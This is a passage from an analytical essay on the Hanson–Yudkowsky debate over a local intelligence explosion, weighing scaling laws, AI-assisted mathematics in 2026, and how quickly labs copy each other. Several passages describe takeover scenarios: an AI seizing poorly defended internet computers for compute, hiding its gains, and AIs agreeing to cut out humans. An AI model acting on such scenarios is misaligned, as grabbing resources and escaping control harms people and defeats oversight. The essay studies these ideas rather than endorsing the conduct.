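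This is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to Hanson's picture of many specialized tools. But a trained model contains at least billions of numbers, and nearly everything useful about them comes from the training text. Lenat was right that AI needed far more content, though he was mistaken about how to supply it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion *tokens* (pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. If each of Cyc's 25 million statements takes ten words, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on more than 40,000 times as much text.

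Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how much the text matters. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

prediction error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text.

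| Network size (N) | Training text (D) | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 |
| 70 million | 1.4 trillion tokens | 2.73 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 billion tokens | 2.90 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 billion tokens | 2.82 |

According to the formula, a model trained on a thousandth of the text can't catch up even with an infinitely large network. This prediction is an extrapolation, because the experiments didn't use so little text (1.4 billion tokens), and it doesn't account for how much more models can learn by training on the same text a few times. Still, it strongly supports Hanson's view that content limits what a mind can do.

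But all of these models learned in much the same way. A better learning method would change the constants in the formula, and experiments with one method can't show by how much. The history of the last ten thousand years has the same limitation because it involves only one kind of brain.

Children show that it is possible to learn from far fewer words. By the age of 13, a child has heard fewer than about 100 million words, or around a hundred thousandth of the amount of text DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because children also learn from seeing and touching things, and evolution may have built in some helpful assumptions. Language models also cover more law and chemistry than any teenager knows. Still, the gap is large enough to support Yudkowsky's view that learning can be improved a lot, though it doesn't show whether that would take a few insights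 or thousands.

### The 2023 scorecard

In 2023 a reader checked the predictions in the debate book that later events could test. Judging by who would have been less surprised by those events, the reader concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. Paul Christiano disagreed with several of the results.

| Subject | Scorecard | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Cyc was promising | Yudkowsky | – |
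| Brain emulation or ordinary AI first | Yudkowsky, slightly | – |
| How easily AIs can share what they learn | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
| Importance of computing power | Hanson | Hanson |
| Importance of human content | Unclear | Hanson |
| Simple, general designs | Unclear | Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky's worst prediction was his guess that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. We can't rule out such a program, but AI progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power. Hanson had written that AI advances when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously, which is a good description of much of what followed.

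On human content, the scorecard weighed AlphaGo Zero against GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and found the evidence too unclear for either man to claim victory. Christiano gave the point to Hanson because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. That was fair in 2023, but the part about new knowledge is now out of date.

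People disagree about sharing because they use the word in two senses. The scorecard favored Hanson because researchers freely adapt published designs and trained networks to new tasks. Christiano, however, observed that developers still mostly train each new model from scratch instead of reusing what the last one learned.

Yudkowsky later claimed credit for predicting the breadth of language models. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it. The scorecard reports not finding that argument in the book. Yudkowsky did argue in the book that an AI couldn't match humans at a job like biology research without being able to learn many other jobs. But that is a claim about breadth, and a broad system could still have a complicated design. The book was also vague about what counted as a big insight. The transformer may be one, but making a large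 model work also takes many small improvements, which Hanson had expected to matter most.

Yudkowsky has also admitted that he was too cautious. In *Follow-ups to the Ngo/Yudkowsky conversation*, he told Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety research, that deep learning in the 2010s had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. He concluded that AI could again turn out more extreme than the cases he felt able to defend. This early generality supports his account of AI in part, but it also counts against it, because it came largely from more computing power and text, which he had considered less important than new insights.

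### Learning beyond human examples

Since 2025, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying it to DeepSeek's already trained V3 model, using problems whose answers a computer could check and no examples of human reasoning to imitate. The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on a difficult American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. It learned to write longer solutions and to go back over its mistakes.

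*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removed the problems supplied by people too. One model generated small programming puzzles, such as working out what input would make a program produce a given output, and then tried to solve them. Running the programs showed whether the answers were right. On average, the model did better at mathematics and coding than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

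This resembles AlphaGo Zero, except that AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters, while these models had already been trained on trillions of words. The "Zero" in their names refers only to the last stage of training.

Researchers still dispute what that last stage, reinforcement learning, adds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when allowed hundreds of attempts. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Training that raises the success rate from 2% to 60% makes the model much more useful, but the model could already solve the problem. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly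 brings out abilities the model had already learned from human text.

I think this argument is sound for short problems but weaker for long ones. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is less than one in a billion (0.9^200). If training raises the success rate of each step to 99.9%, the chance is 82%. The model could already do every step, but now it can usually complete a proof that it would almost never have completed before. A small gain in how accurately people pass on knowledge can transform a culture for much the same reason.

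In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI will soon gain less and less from human data and will have to learn mainly from its own experience. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more. A proof checker could determine with certainty whether each one was correct, an advantage that mathematics shares with Go. Many other activities lack this advantage, because nobody can check a business strategy or a new law 100 million times.

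*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, roughly 20 times the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, and that AI developers will have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. If AI progress slowed sharply once the text ran out, that would support Hanson's emphasis on inherited content. Continued progress through practice would support Yudkowsky, but only if the practice improved models across a wide range of work.

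*Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to Hanson's view. It compares large models to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered, and argues that it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents on the way to becoming superhuman. A language model condenses what millions of people have written, much as a price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know.

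Alison Gopnik, the psychologist in the group, had earlier worked on a test of the difference between passing on knowledge and inventing something. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with drawing but doesn't help, and a teapot, which has a round base that can be traced. The models chose well less often than the people did. But those models are now several generations old, and their failures are weak evidence of what later systems can't invent.

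The comparison with cultural technologies explains very well where a model's knowledge comes from, and it fits the point in the chimpanzee debate that AI training already includes human culture. It explains less well what models do after practice, because libraries have long held almost everything number theorists know without being able to prove theorems.

### What the results of 2026 drew on

In 2026, AI systems helped solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Some of these results relied on earlier human work much more than others.

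The new factoring records involved the least new mathematics. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two primes whose product is a given very large number. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that two people using AI coding agents raised it to 862 and then 896 bits in September. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, by the standard formula for the number field sieve, the best known method for such numbers. This was excellent engineering with methods humans had already developed, and it shows how much unused value existing knowledge can contain.

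The elliptic-curve records needed more searching. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions from which all the others follow. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The curves are new, but the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to *Race to Find High-Ranking Curves Shows AI's Current Limits*, a 2026 article in Quanta Magazine.

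The recent results on fluids also followed a known route. In September, Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, described work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster that built on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof follows one of the paths experts had expected. It finds an approximate solution by computer and then shows that an exact one lies nearby. The hard part was carrying out this approach, which specialists already knew in outline.

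The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most informative case. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the best estimate. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all his checks of the proof succeeded.

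Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of a much older one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove a version of the hypothesis for a different number system. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a function that is zero at every solution. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, so the equation has at most d solutions. If the function vanishes m times at each solution, there are at most d/m solutions. Mathematicians call this repeated vanishing multiplicity, and ordinary whole numbers seem to have nothing like it.

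Alpöge chose a simple setting in which two different ideas worked together, and found a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then found a substitute for multiplicity. It proposed handling a sum of length X by chaining about √X theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. A sum of length one million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians, and said there were tens of others like it. He also admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics involved.

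The proof relied overwhelmingly on existing human mathematics. On a first look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theory connecting different areas of number theory. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces the hardest estimate to theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, all of which mathematicians had developed for other purposes.

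Hanson can fairly say that nobody in 1859, however clever, could have produced this proof, because the tools didn't exist. But number theorists had those tools and didn't find it. Here the available knowledge was nearly the same for everyone while the minds using it differed, a comparison that human history couldn't provide. This suggests that a different kind of mind can get much more out of the same knowledge.

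The comparison isn't perfect. No single mathematician knows all the fields involved as well as Claude does, so part of its advantage was broader knowledge. Claude could also work much faster than a person. And it had an expert guide, whose knowledge seems to have been necessary, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. But guidance isn't always needed. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most from a single prompt. One of the company's models had earlier disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the model had used highly non-trivial human mathematics, but thought that no human deserved credit for the solution, Quanta Magazine reports.

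It is also too early to tell how much of the Riemann proof is new. Experts told Quanta that they could not make sense of Alpöge's short outline, and he expects the argument to become far simpler. Rubinstein reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. If the proof eventually comes down to a few powerful ideas, it will look like the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind, but if it remains a long assembly of known techniques, it will look more like Hanson's many small contributions, combined by a system that had read all of them.

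A better test would be to train a strong model only on mathematics published before 1950 and see whether it could develop the missing tools itself. But the model would have far less text to learn from, so it would probably reason worse as well as know less. Language models learn to reason largely from the same text they learn facts from, so removing their knowledge without reducing their intelligence is as hard as it would be with a child.

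## What each view implies for a local intelligence explosion

To forecast a local explosion, Hanson and Yudkowsky needed a theory of human power, but they also had to estimate how far an AI would have to grow to outdo everyone else and whether its rivals could keep up as it grew.

### Odds and doublings

In 2008, Hanson gave a chance of under 1% that a single hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without warning, "from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%, and Yudkowsky didn't correct him. To move from 1% to 10%, a person would need evidence that is eleven times as likely to turn up if a local explosion is coming as if it isn't.

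A few weeks later Hanson estimated how much growth the scenario required. He rounded the world's population up to ten billion, or ten powers of ten, and reasoned that an AI able to take over the world would need roughly that many times the capability of one person. It would presumably start far below one person's capability, so he put the total growth at more than twenty powers of ten, or about sixty doublings, all within about a week.

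Yudkowsky replied that twenty powers of ten in a week didn't sound right to him either. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point. The AI would then improve by between two and six powers of ten (about 7 to 20 doublings) before it could build machines out of individual molecules, and more growth would follow. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years.

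| Growth needed | Doubling time if it takes a week | Doubling time if it takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 doublings | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 20 doublings | 8.4 hours | 37 days |
| 7 doublings | 1 day | 104 days |

The slowest of these rates is no longer unusual. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length is not the same as power, but a two-year foom need not involve an unheard-of speed. It would, however, require one project to grow this fast while the others did not, which would be unusual. Hanson also pointed out that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

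Hanson's twenty insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness, fall forty doublings short of his requirement but are just enough to reach the top of Yudkowsky's range. The number of doublings a project needs depends heavily on where it starts. A company that already earned a thousandth of the world's income would need only about ten to match everyone else, because 2^10 is roughly a thousand.

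Yudkowsky thought the first ten doublings might come easily. He argued that scientists spend much of their time on false leads, bad ideas and bathroom breaks, and guessed that removing this waste would speed up the mental part of research at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that a person can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

### First movers and latecomers

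The motion in the 2011 debate was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. Yudkowsky argued for it and lost more of his supporters than Hanson did. Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that his win probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

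Hanson wrote in 2013 that gains had spread more equally with each past transition. The first humans left almost nothing to the other apes, whereas the first farmers soon had neighbors who copied them. Northern Europe came closest to taking over the world through industry, he said, but its regions needed each other and a large outside economy, and other countries could copy them. In 2008 he had attributed the smaller gaps in farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily.

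The best evidence that latecomers can grow faster comes from industrialization. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 1991*, Britain took 58 years to double its output per person from 1780, Japan took 34 years from 1885, and South Korea took 11 years from 1966. South Korea could buy machines and borrow methods that British inventors had spent generations developing. If most of what makes an economy productive is content of this kind, arriving late is an advantage, as long as somebody will sell or teach you the content.

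Three transitions are a small sample, however, and Hanson himself called them a useful but weak guide. They also don't settle who counts as a latecomer, since a rival AI company can copy a better training method but a person can't apply it to their own brain.

Hanson also listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best firm in an ordinary industry, such as lawnmowers, pulls ahead of its competitors. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when earlier wins help a firm win again, and when firms work for a long time before anyone compares their products. They are smaller when firms buy parts from each other, share standards or leak information. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added that leads grow when competitors build their systems very differently, and when a firm's output quickly becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought these two factors, together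 with the tendency of earlier wins to help produce later ones, explained why human brains had taken over the world and a set of self-improving tools had not.

### Engelbart's tools

In November 2008 Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which develops a set of tools that help to improve one another. He had in mind the tools of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself and stays hidden until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

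Engelbart came closer to trying it than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 he proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, and therefore better at improving computers. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had visited the future and seen modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

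Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools improved the wrong part of the work. A word processor saves retyping, but it doesn't help with the hidden mental labor of finding a good argument. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the effort tenfold, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. His team also produced very little of the technology it used. If a group produces 1% of its progress and gets the rest from outside, improving its own work by 50% speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%.

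The gains also didn't feed back strongly. Yudkowsky imagined a 50% boost that leads to another 10% and then another 1%, which together multiply productivity by 1.67 (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01). That is far too little to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains. He expected a different outcome if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the work outsiders do.

Both men therefore attribute Engelbart's failure partly to his dependence on everyone else, but they disagree about whether an AI project would have to be as dependent.

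### Dreams of self-sufficiency

Hanson's 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky" argues that people who think about the future keep imagining small groups that provide for themselves, as our ancestors' tribes did. For example, they picture self-sufficient colonies in space, although such colonies would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica, where hardly anybody wants to build them. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but small groups that trade stay far ahead of them. Hanson saw the local intelligence explosion as another case of imagined self-sufficiency, because it requires a field in which a small team can keep making advances without waiting for anyone else's, and in which those advances alone are enough to take over the world.

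Yudkowsky thought that technology determines how much a group can do for itself. He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because computers depend on a chain of chip factories that nobody could build then. A machine that could assemble almost anything from atoms, including copies of itself, might be enough for a takeover if it came with a library of designs. Yudkowsky described such a machine as swallowing its own supply chain, since improvements inside it would lead to others without an outside supplier.

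Hanson objected that automation need not make production local. One group could automate one step and ship its product to the next group. Yudkowsky answered that ordinary computers did their own processing, even though it cost almost nothing to send hard jobs to specialized machines elsewhere. Hanson replied that this arrangement suited current conditions, and he doubted that anyone knew which way those conditions would change. Yudkowsky's example is weaker now, since phones and laptops send much of their AI work to distant data centers.

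Today's AI developers are a long way from doing all their suppliers' work themselves. Most of them rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make their best chips, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A software explosion could still happen on the chips a company already has. To keep growing after that, the company would need its suppliers, who could raise their prices or sell to its rivals.

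### A project with 5% of the innovators

Simple arithmetic shows how much trade and leaks matter. Suppose 5 of the world's 100 equally productive innovators work on one AI project, and the other 95 share all their discoveries with each other. If nothing passes between the two groups, the project's innovators would each have to become 19 times as productive to match the others' combined output (95/5 = 19). If the project had only 1 of the 100 innovators, that person would have to become 99 times as productive.

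Now let discoveries cross the wall. Let c be the share of outside discoveries that the project can absorb, d the share of its own that leak out, and p the productivity of its people compared with the others:

project's gain = 5p + 95c

everyone else's gain = 95 + 5pd

The two are equal when p = 19 × (1 − c)/(1 − d).

| Outside discoveries absorbed (c) | Own discoveries leaked (d) | Productivity needed to match the rest (p) |
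|---|---|---|
| None | None | 19 |
| 90% | 90% | 19 |
| 90% | 50% | 3.8 |
| 90% | None | 1.9 |

When leaks are equal in both directions, the project still needs to be 19 times as productive to gain as much as the rest of the world. But if most knowledge leaks, falling short of that matters little, because everybody knows nearly the same things. With 90% leaking each way, a project of ordinary productivity gains 91% as much as the rest of the world, compared with about 5% without leaks. Hanson expects the AI industry to work this way, with enough sharing that projects can easily keep up but struggle to get ahead.

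Yudkowsky's scenario is the last row of the table. The project reads nearly everything that others publish and shares nothing, so its people (or its AIs) need less than a twofold productivity advantage over outsiders. At the debate, he told the audience that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. This is a sensible plan for anyone trying to win such a race, but it fails if enough rivals adopt it, because there is then much less published work to absorb.

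### Why an AI might keep its gains

Yudkowsky thought the gains from an AI project would stay local even without much secrecy. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" (December 2008), he wrote that AI developers could sometimes download raw data for their program, but almost never knowledge that another program had already digested. Two AIs that each form their own idea of an apple effectively think about apples in different languages. An improvement to one AI's source code would be just as hard to use in an AI with a different design. It would therefore be far easier for an AI to improve itself than to sell the improvement to another AI.

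Hanson replied that this described academic AI, where researchers gain more from novelty than from compatibility. New technologies often start in many styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle into a standard form. Once companies have customers and suppliers, they have strong reasons to match each other's standards. He added that people who start from scratch seldom beat established groups that share their improvements.

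Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about deliberate secrecy in 2011. Hanson said that Silicon Valley companies accept that departing employees will take some secrets with them, because the companies gain other firms' secrets the same way. Yudkowsky asked whether any industry's members traded innovations with each other while withholding them from outsiders, but couldn't think of one. He pointed out that the US National Security Agency pays for secrecy and gets it. Hanson wondered why ordinary firms didn't buy more secrecy if it was so affordable.

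Computing power is harder to share than ideas, because a chip can't be in two places at once. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that knows how to improve itself but would need fifty years to finish. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a larger cluster. Even if ten thousand times as much hardware made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each later improvement would run on the larger system. The AI could also defend the machines against its rivals. But every competent AI developer can rent computers too, so the new hardware produces a lasting lead only if somebody gets most of it first.

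Hanson accepted that one project could pull ahead through brain emulation, though he thought this was relatively unlikely. An emulated brain is useless until it is nearly perfect, and then it suddenly works as well as a person. If computers were already cheap when one team solved the last problem in modeling brain cells, that team could run a great many emulations before anyone else had any, and gain enormous economic power. Because emulations inherit the content of human minds, this could happen even if Hanson is entirely right about why humans became powerful.

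### Four combinations

Whether an AI's power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge or mostly from intelligence, the gains may spread to other projects or stay with the project that made them.

| | Gains spread | Gains stay with one project |
|---|---|---|
| **Power comes mostly from content** | Many developers improve together by sharing what they learn. This is Hanson's forecast. | One company pulls ahead because only it has certain data, customers or practical know-how. |
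| **Power comes mostly from intelligence** | Developers quickly copy a few great insights, and AIs as a group leave people behind. | One AI uses each insight to find the next and outgrows everyone. This is Yudkowsky's forecast. |

Neither man emphasized the other two combinations, content that stays local and deep insight that spreads, but both are plausible. TSMC's lead in making advanced chips owes much to know-how that is hard to write down, and competitors with plenty of money and talent have struggled to match it. The transformer was closer to a deep insight, but Google published it, and within a few years competitors had built their businesses on it.

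At the 2011 debate, an audience member said that one key idea is easier to leak than a vast database of knowledge "all kind of linked together in a useful way". Hanson answered that with many small secrets, one team might have thirty that its rivals lack while the rivals have thirty of their own, so no one gets far ahead.

His answer is right about averages. Suppose there are 60 secret insights, each worth a 5% improvement, and a coin toss decides which of two teams has each one. The leading team will typically have about six more than the other and be around 35% ahead. If one insight were worth as much as all 60, the team that had it would be nearly 19 times as good as the other (1.05^60). Large insights therefore make large leads more likely, as Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed. But neither lead lasts if the other team can copy the insights behind it, and we can infer very little about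 copying from the source of human power.

Hanson later called this property *lumpiness*. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that innovation is mostly not lumpy. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over the years, and in every academic field the most cited papers get only a small part of all citations. He admitted that AlphaGo was a lump, but no larger than others in the past 70 years of computing. The evidence from citations is weak because it looks much the same in every field, so it probably can't show whether AI is lumpier than other fields.

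Beliefs about the race also affect how much people share. Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology. Some advance so gradually that nobody dominates even if everyone keeps secrets. Others are steep enough for one group to win by compounding its gains, but only if developers don't share. The rest contain cliffs, where one discovery lets a single group take over regardless of any agreements among the others. He put molecular manufacturing in the second category and AI in the third. Hanson had warned that expecting a winner to take everything can make it happen, because people who think they are in a total war stop trading. By Yudkowsky's account, that warning applies only to the second category. If AI belongs there, secrecy is partly a choice, and it could let one group dominate, as Yudkowsky expected, when sharing would have led to the broader growth Hanson expected.

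### Leads and copying in 2025 and 2026

Developers copy each other quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, published its training method and reported that R1 did about as well as o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to teach reasoning to smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

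This undermines Yudkowsky's argument about the apple. The models had different internal designs and could not have usefully exchanged parameters, but they could all learn from text. Human language is the shared standard that Hanson expected, though neither man predicted that AIs would exchange knowledge by learning from each other's text.

Some of the trade is involuntary. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material. If Anthropic is right, a company can hardly sell access to a model without letting competitors copy some of the model's abilities.

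*Open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. They were still some months behind at the end of 2026. Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight group on one independent index on 3 December, a month after its parameters became public. These leads are short by the standards of most industries, and far shorter than the decades it took to copy British factories.

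However, a follower that copies public models catches up only with what the leaders have released. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees were already debating whether to keep such models for internal use. If the companies do, rivals can't learn from the outputs, and the true gap may be much larger than three months. Yudkowsky's project in the basement would also have kept its models internal.

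But Axios describes two companies in this position, and Google is also among the leaders in public models. The hidden advantages of several projects may roughly cancel out, as Hanson's thirty secrets do. The public record can't show whether one of the hidden models is far ahead of the others.

On the whole, these years look like a mixture that neither man forecast. Language models learn mainly from a public stock of human text, so every developer can absorb most of the same content. But each company keeps its trained parameters and best methods private for as long as it can. In the earlier example's terms, c is high, and d is low at first but rises within months. Hanson was right that no project would get very far ahead during this period, although companies share less willingly than he expected.

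### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR has also looked at whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

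That is a modest form of the feedback Yudkowsky described. Returns to research above 1 would strengthen it, but published estimates don't settle whether returns are that high. A doubled pace is still much slower than a foom, and much of what gives people and companies power falls outside "well-specified tasks."

Anthropic is more cautious about the present. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR said Anthropic's risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's estimate is the better evidence of what had already happened, because it comes from outsiders who saw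 the data.

Other outsiders can't check it fully. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This reason also bears on locality, since Anthropic evidently believes that its gains would spread if it published the evidence, and that it can delay this by withholding it.

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and one company's acceleration doesn't show that it is gaining on its competitors. Suppose two companies start level, and one company's models double in ability every two months while the other's double every four. After a year, the first company's models have improved 64-fold and the second's 8-fold, so the first company's models are eight times as able. If both companies' models double every two months, neither company has a lead, even though the first company's progress is the same as before.

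Progress seems to be accelerating across the field. The 3.6-month doubling time is for AI as a whole, and OpenAI's models produced hundreds of new mathematical results a few weeks before Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. For a local explosion, one company would have to speed up much more than the rest, or get so far ahead that its rivals could no longer follow. There was no public evidence of either by early December 2026. But the faster progress is, the further behind a rival falls during the same delay in copying, so a lead of a few months may matter more in the future than it has so far.

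### Where they stand now

Hanson still thinks a local explosion is unlikely. He told AI Impacts that the chance was not zero but that many people overestimated it, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That timetable now looks much too long, but his argument about locality doesn't depend on it. He also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

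In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that in 2023 Hanson put the chance of a fast takeoff that ends the world at less than 1%. This is a narrower event than the one he gave odds on in 2008, since an AI could take over without killing everyone. Hanson told him that any corporation is already a superintelligence of sorts. It can do far more than one person and can improve itself, yet corporations don't take over the world. People already use code to improve warehouses and warehouses to improve everything else, and they put their money wherever improvement is cheapest. Anyone who predicts that one system will suddenly improve much faster must therefore explain what everybody else has overlooked.

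The comparison with corporations is useful but limited, because a corporation can't copy its best engineer ten thousand times or run its staff at fifty times their normal speed. An AI company that could do both might improve at a very different rate from any earlier firm, though its rivals' rates might change too.

Yudkowsky has changed the details of his 2008 scenario more than its conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. Sable, the AI in their fictional example, belongs to a large company with a huge number of chips. They call for an international ban, with governments monitoring large collections of AI chips. Their argument applies whether one company builds superintelligence far ahead of the others or ten build it at about the same time, because they think no company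 knows how to make it safe.

As early as 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that even if AIs shared all their improvements and stayed level with each other, they could agree to cut out slow, defenseless humans. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by robbing or killing people. Whether an intelligence explosion is local therefore affects Hanson's outlook more than Yudkowsky's. If many AIs hold power, Hanson expects them to restrain one another in ways that also protect humans, while Yudkowsky expects that restraint to protect only the AIs.

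Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position between these two. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They want institutional reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

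This resembles Hanson's view that power depends on the rest of the economy, but it doesn't require developers to share anything. A company might keep a large lead in software and still have to wait for hospitals to run trials, courts to approve contracts and builders to finish power stations. The wait would give competitors time to catch up and governments time to respond. Its length depends on whether the AI needs those institutions, and Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable one would find a way around them.
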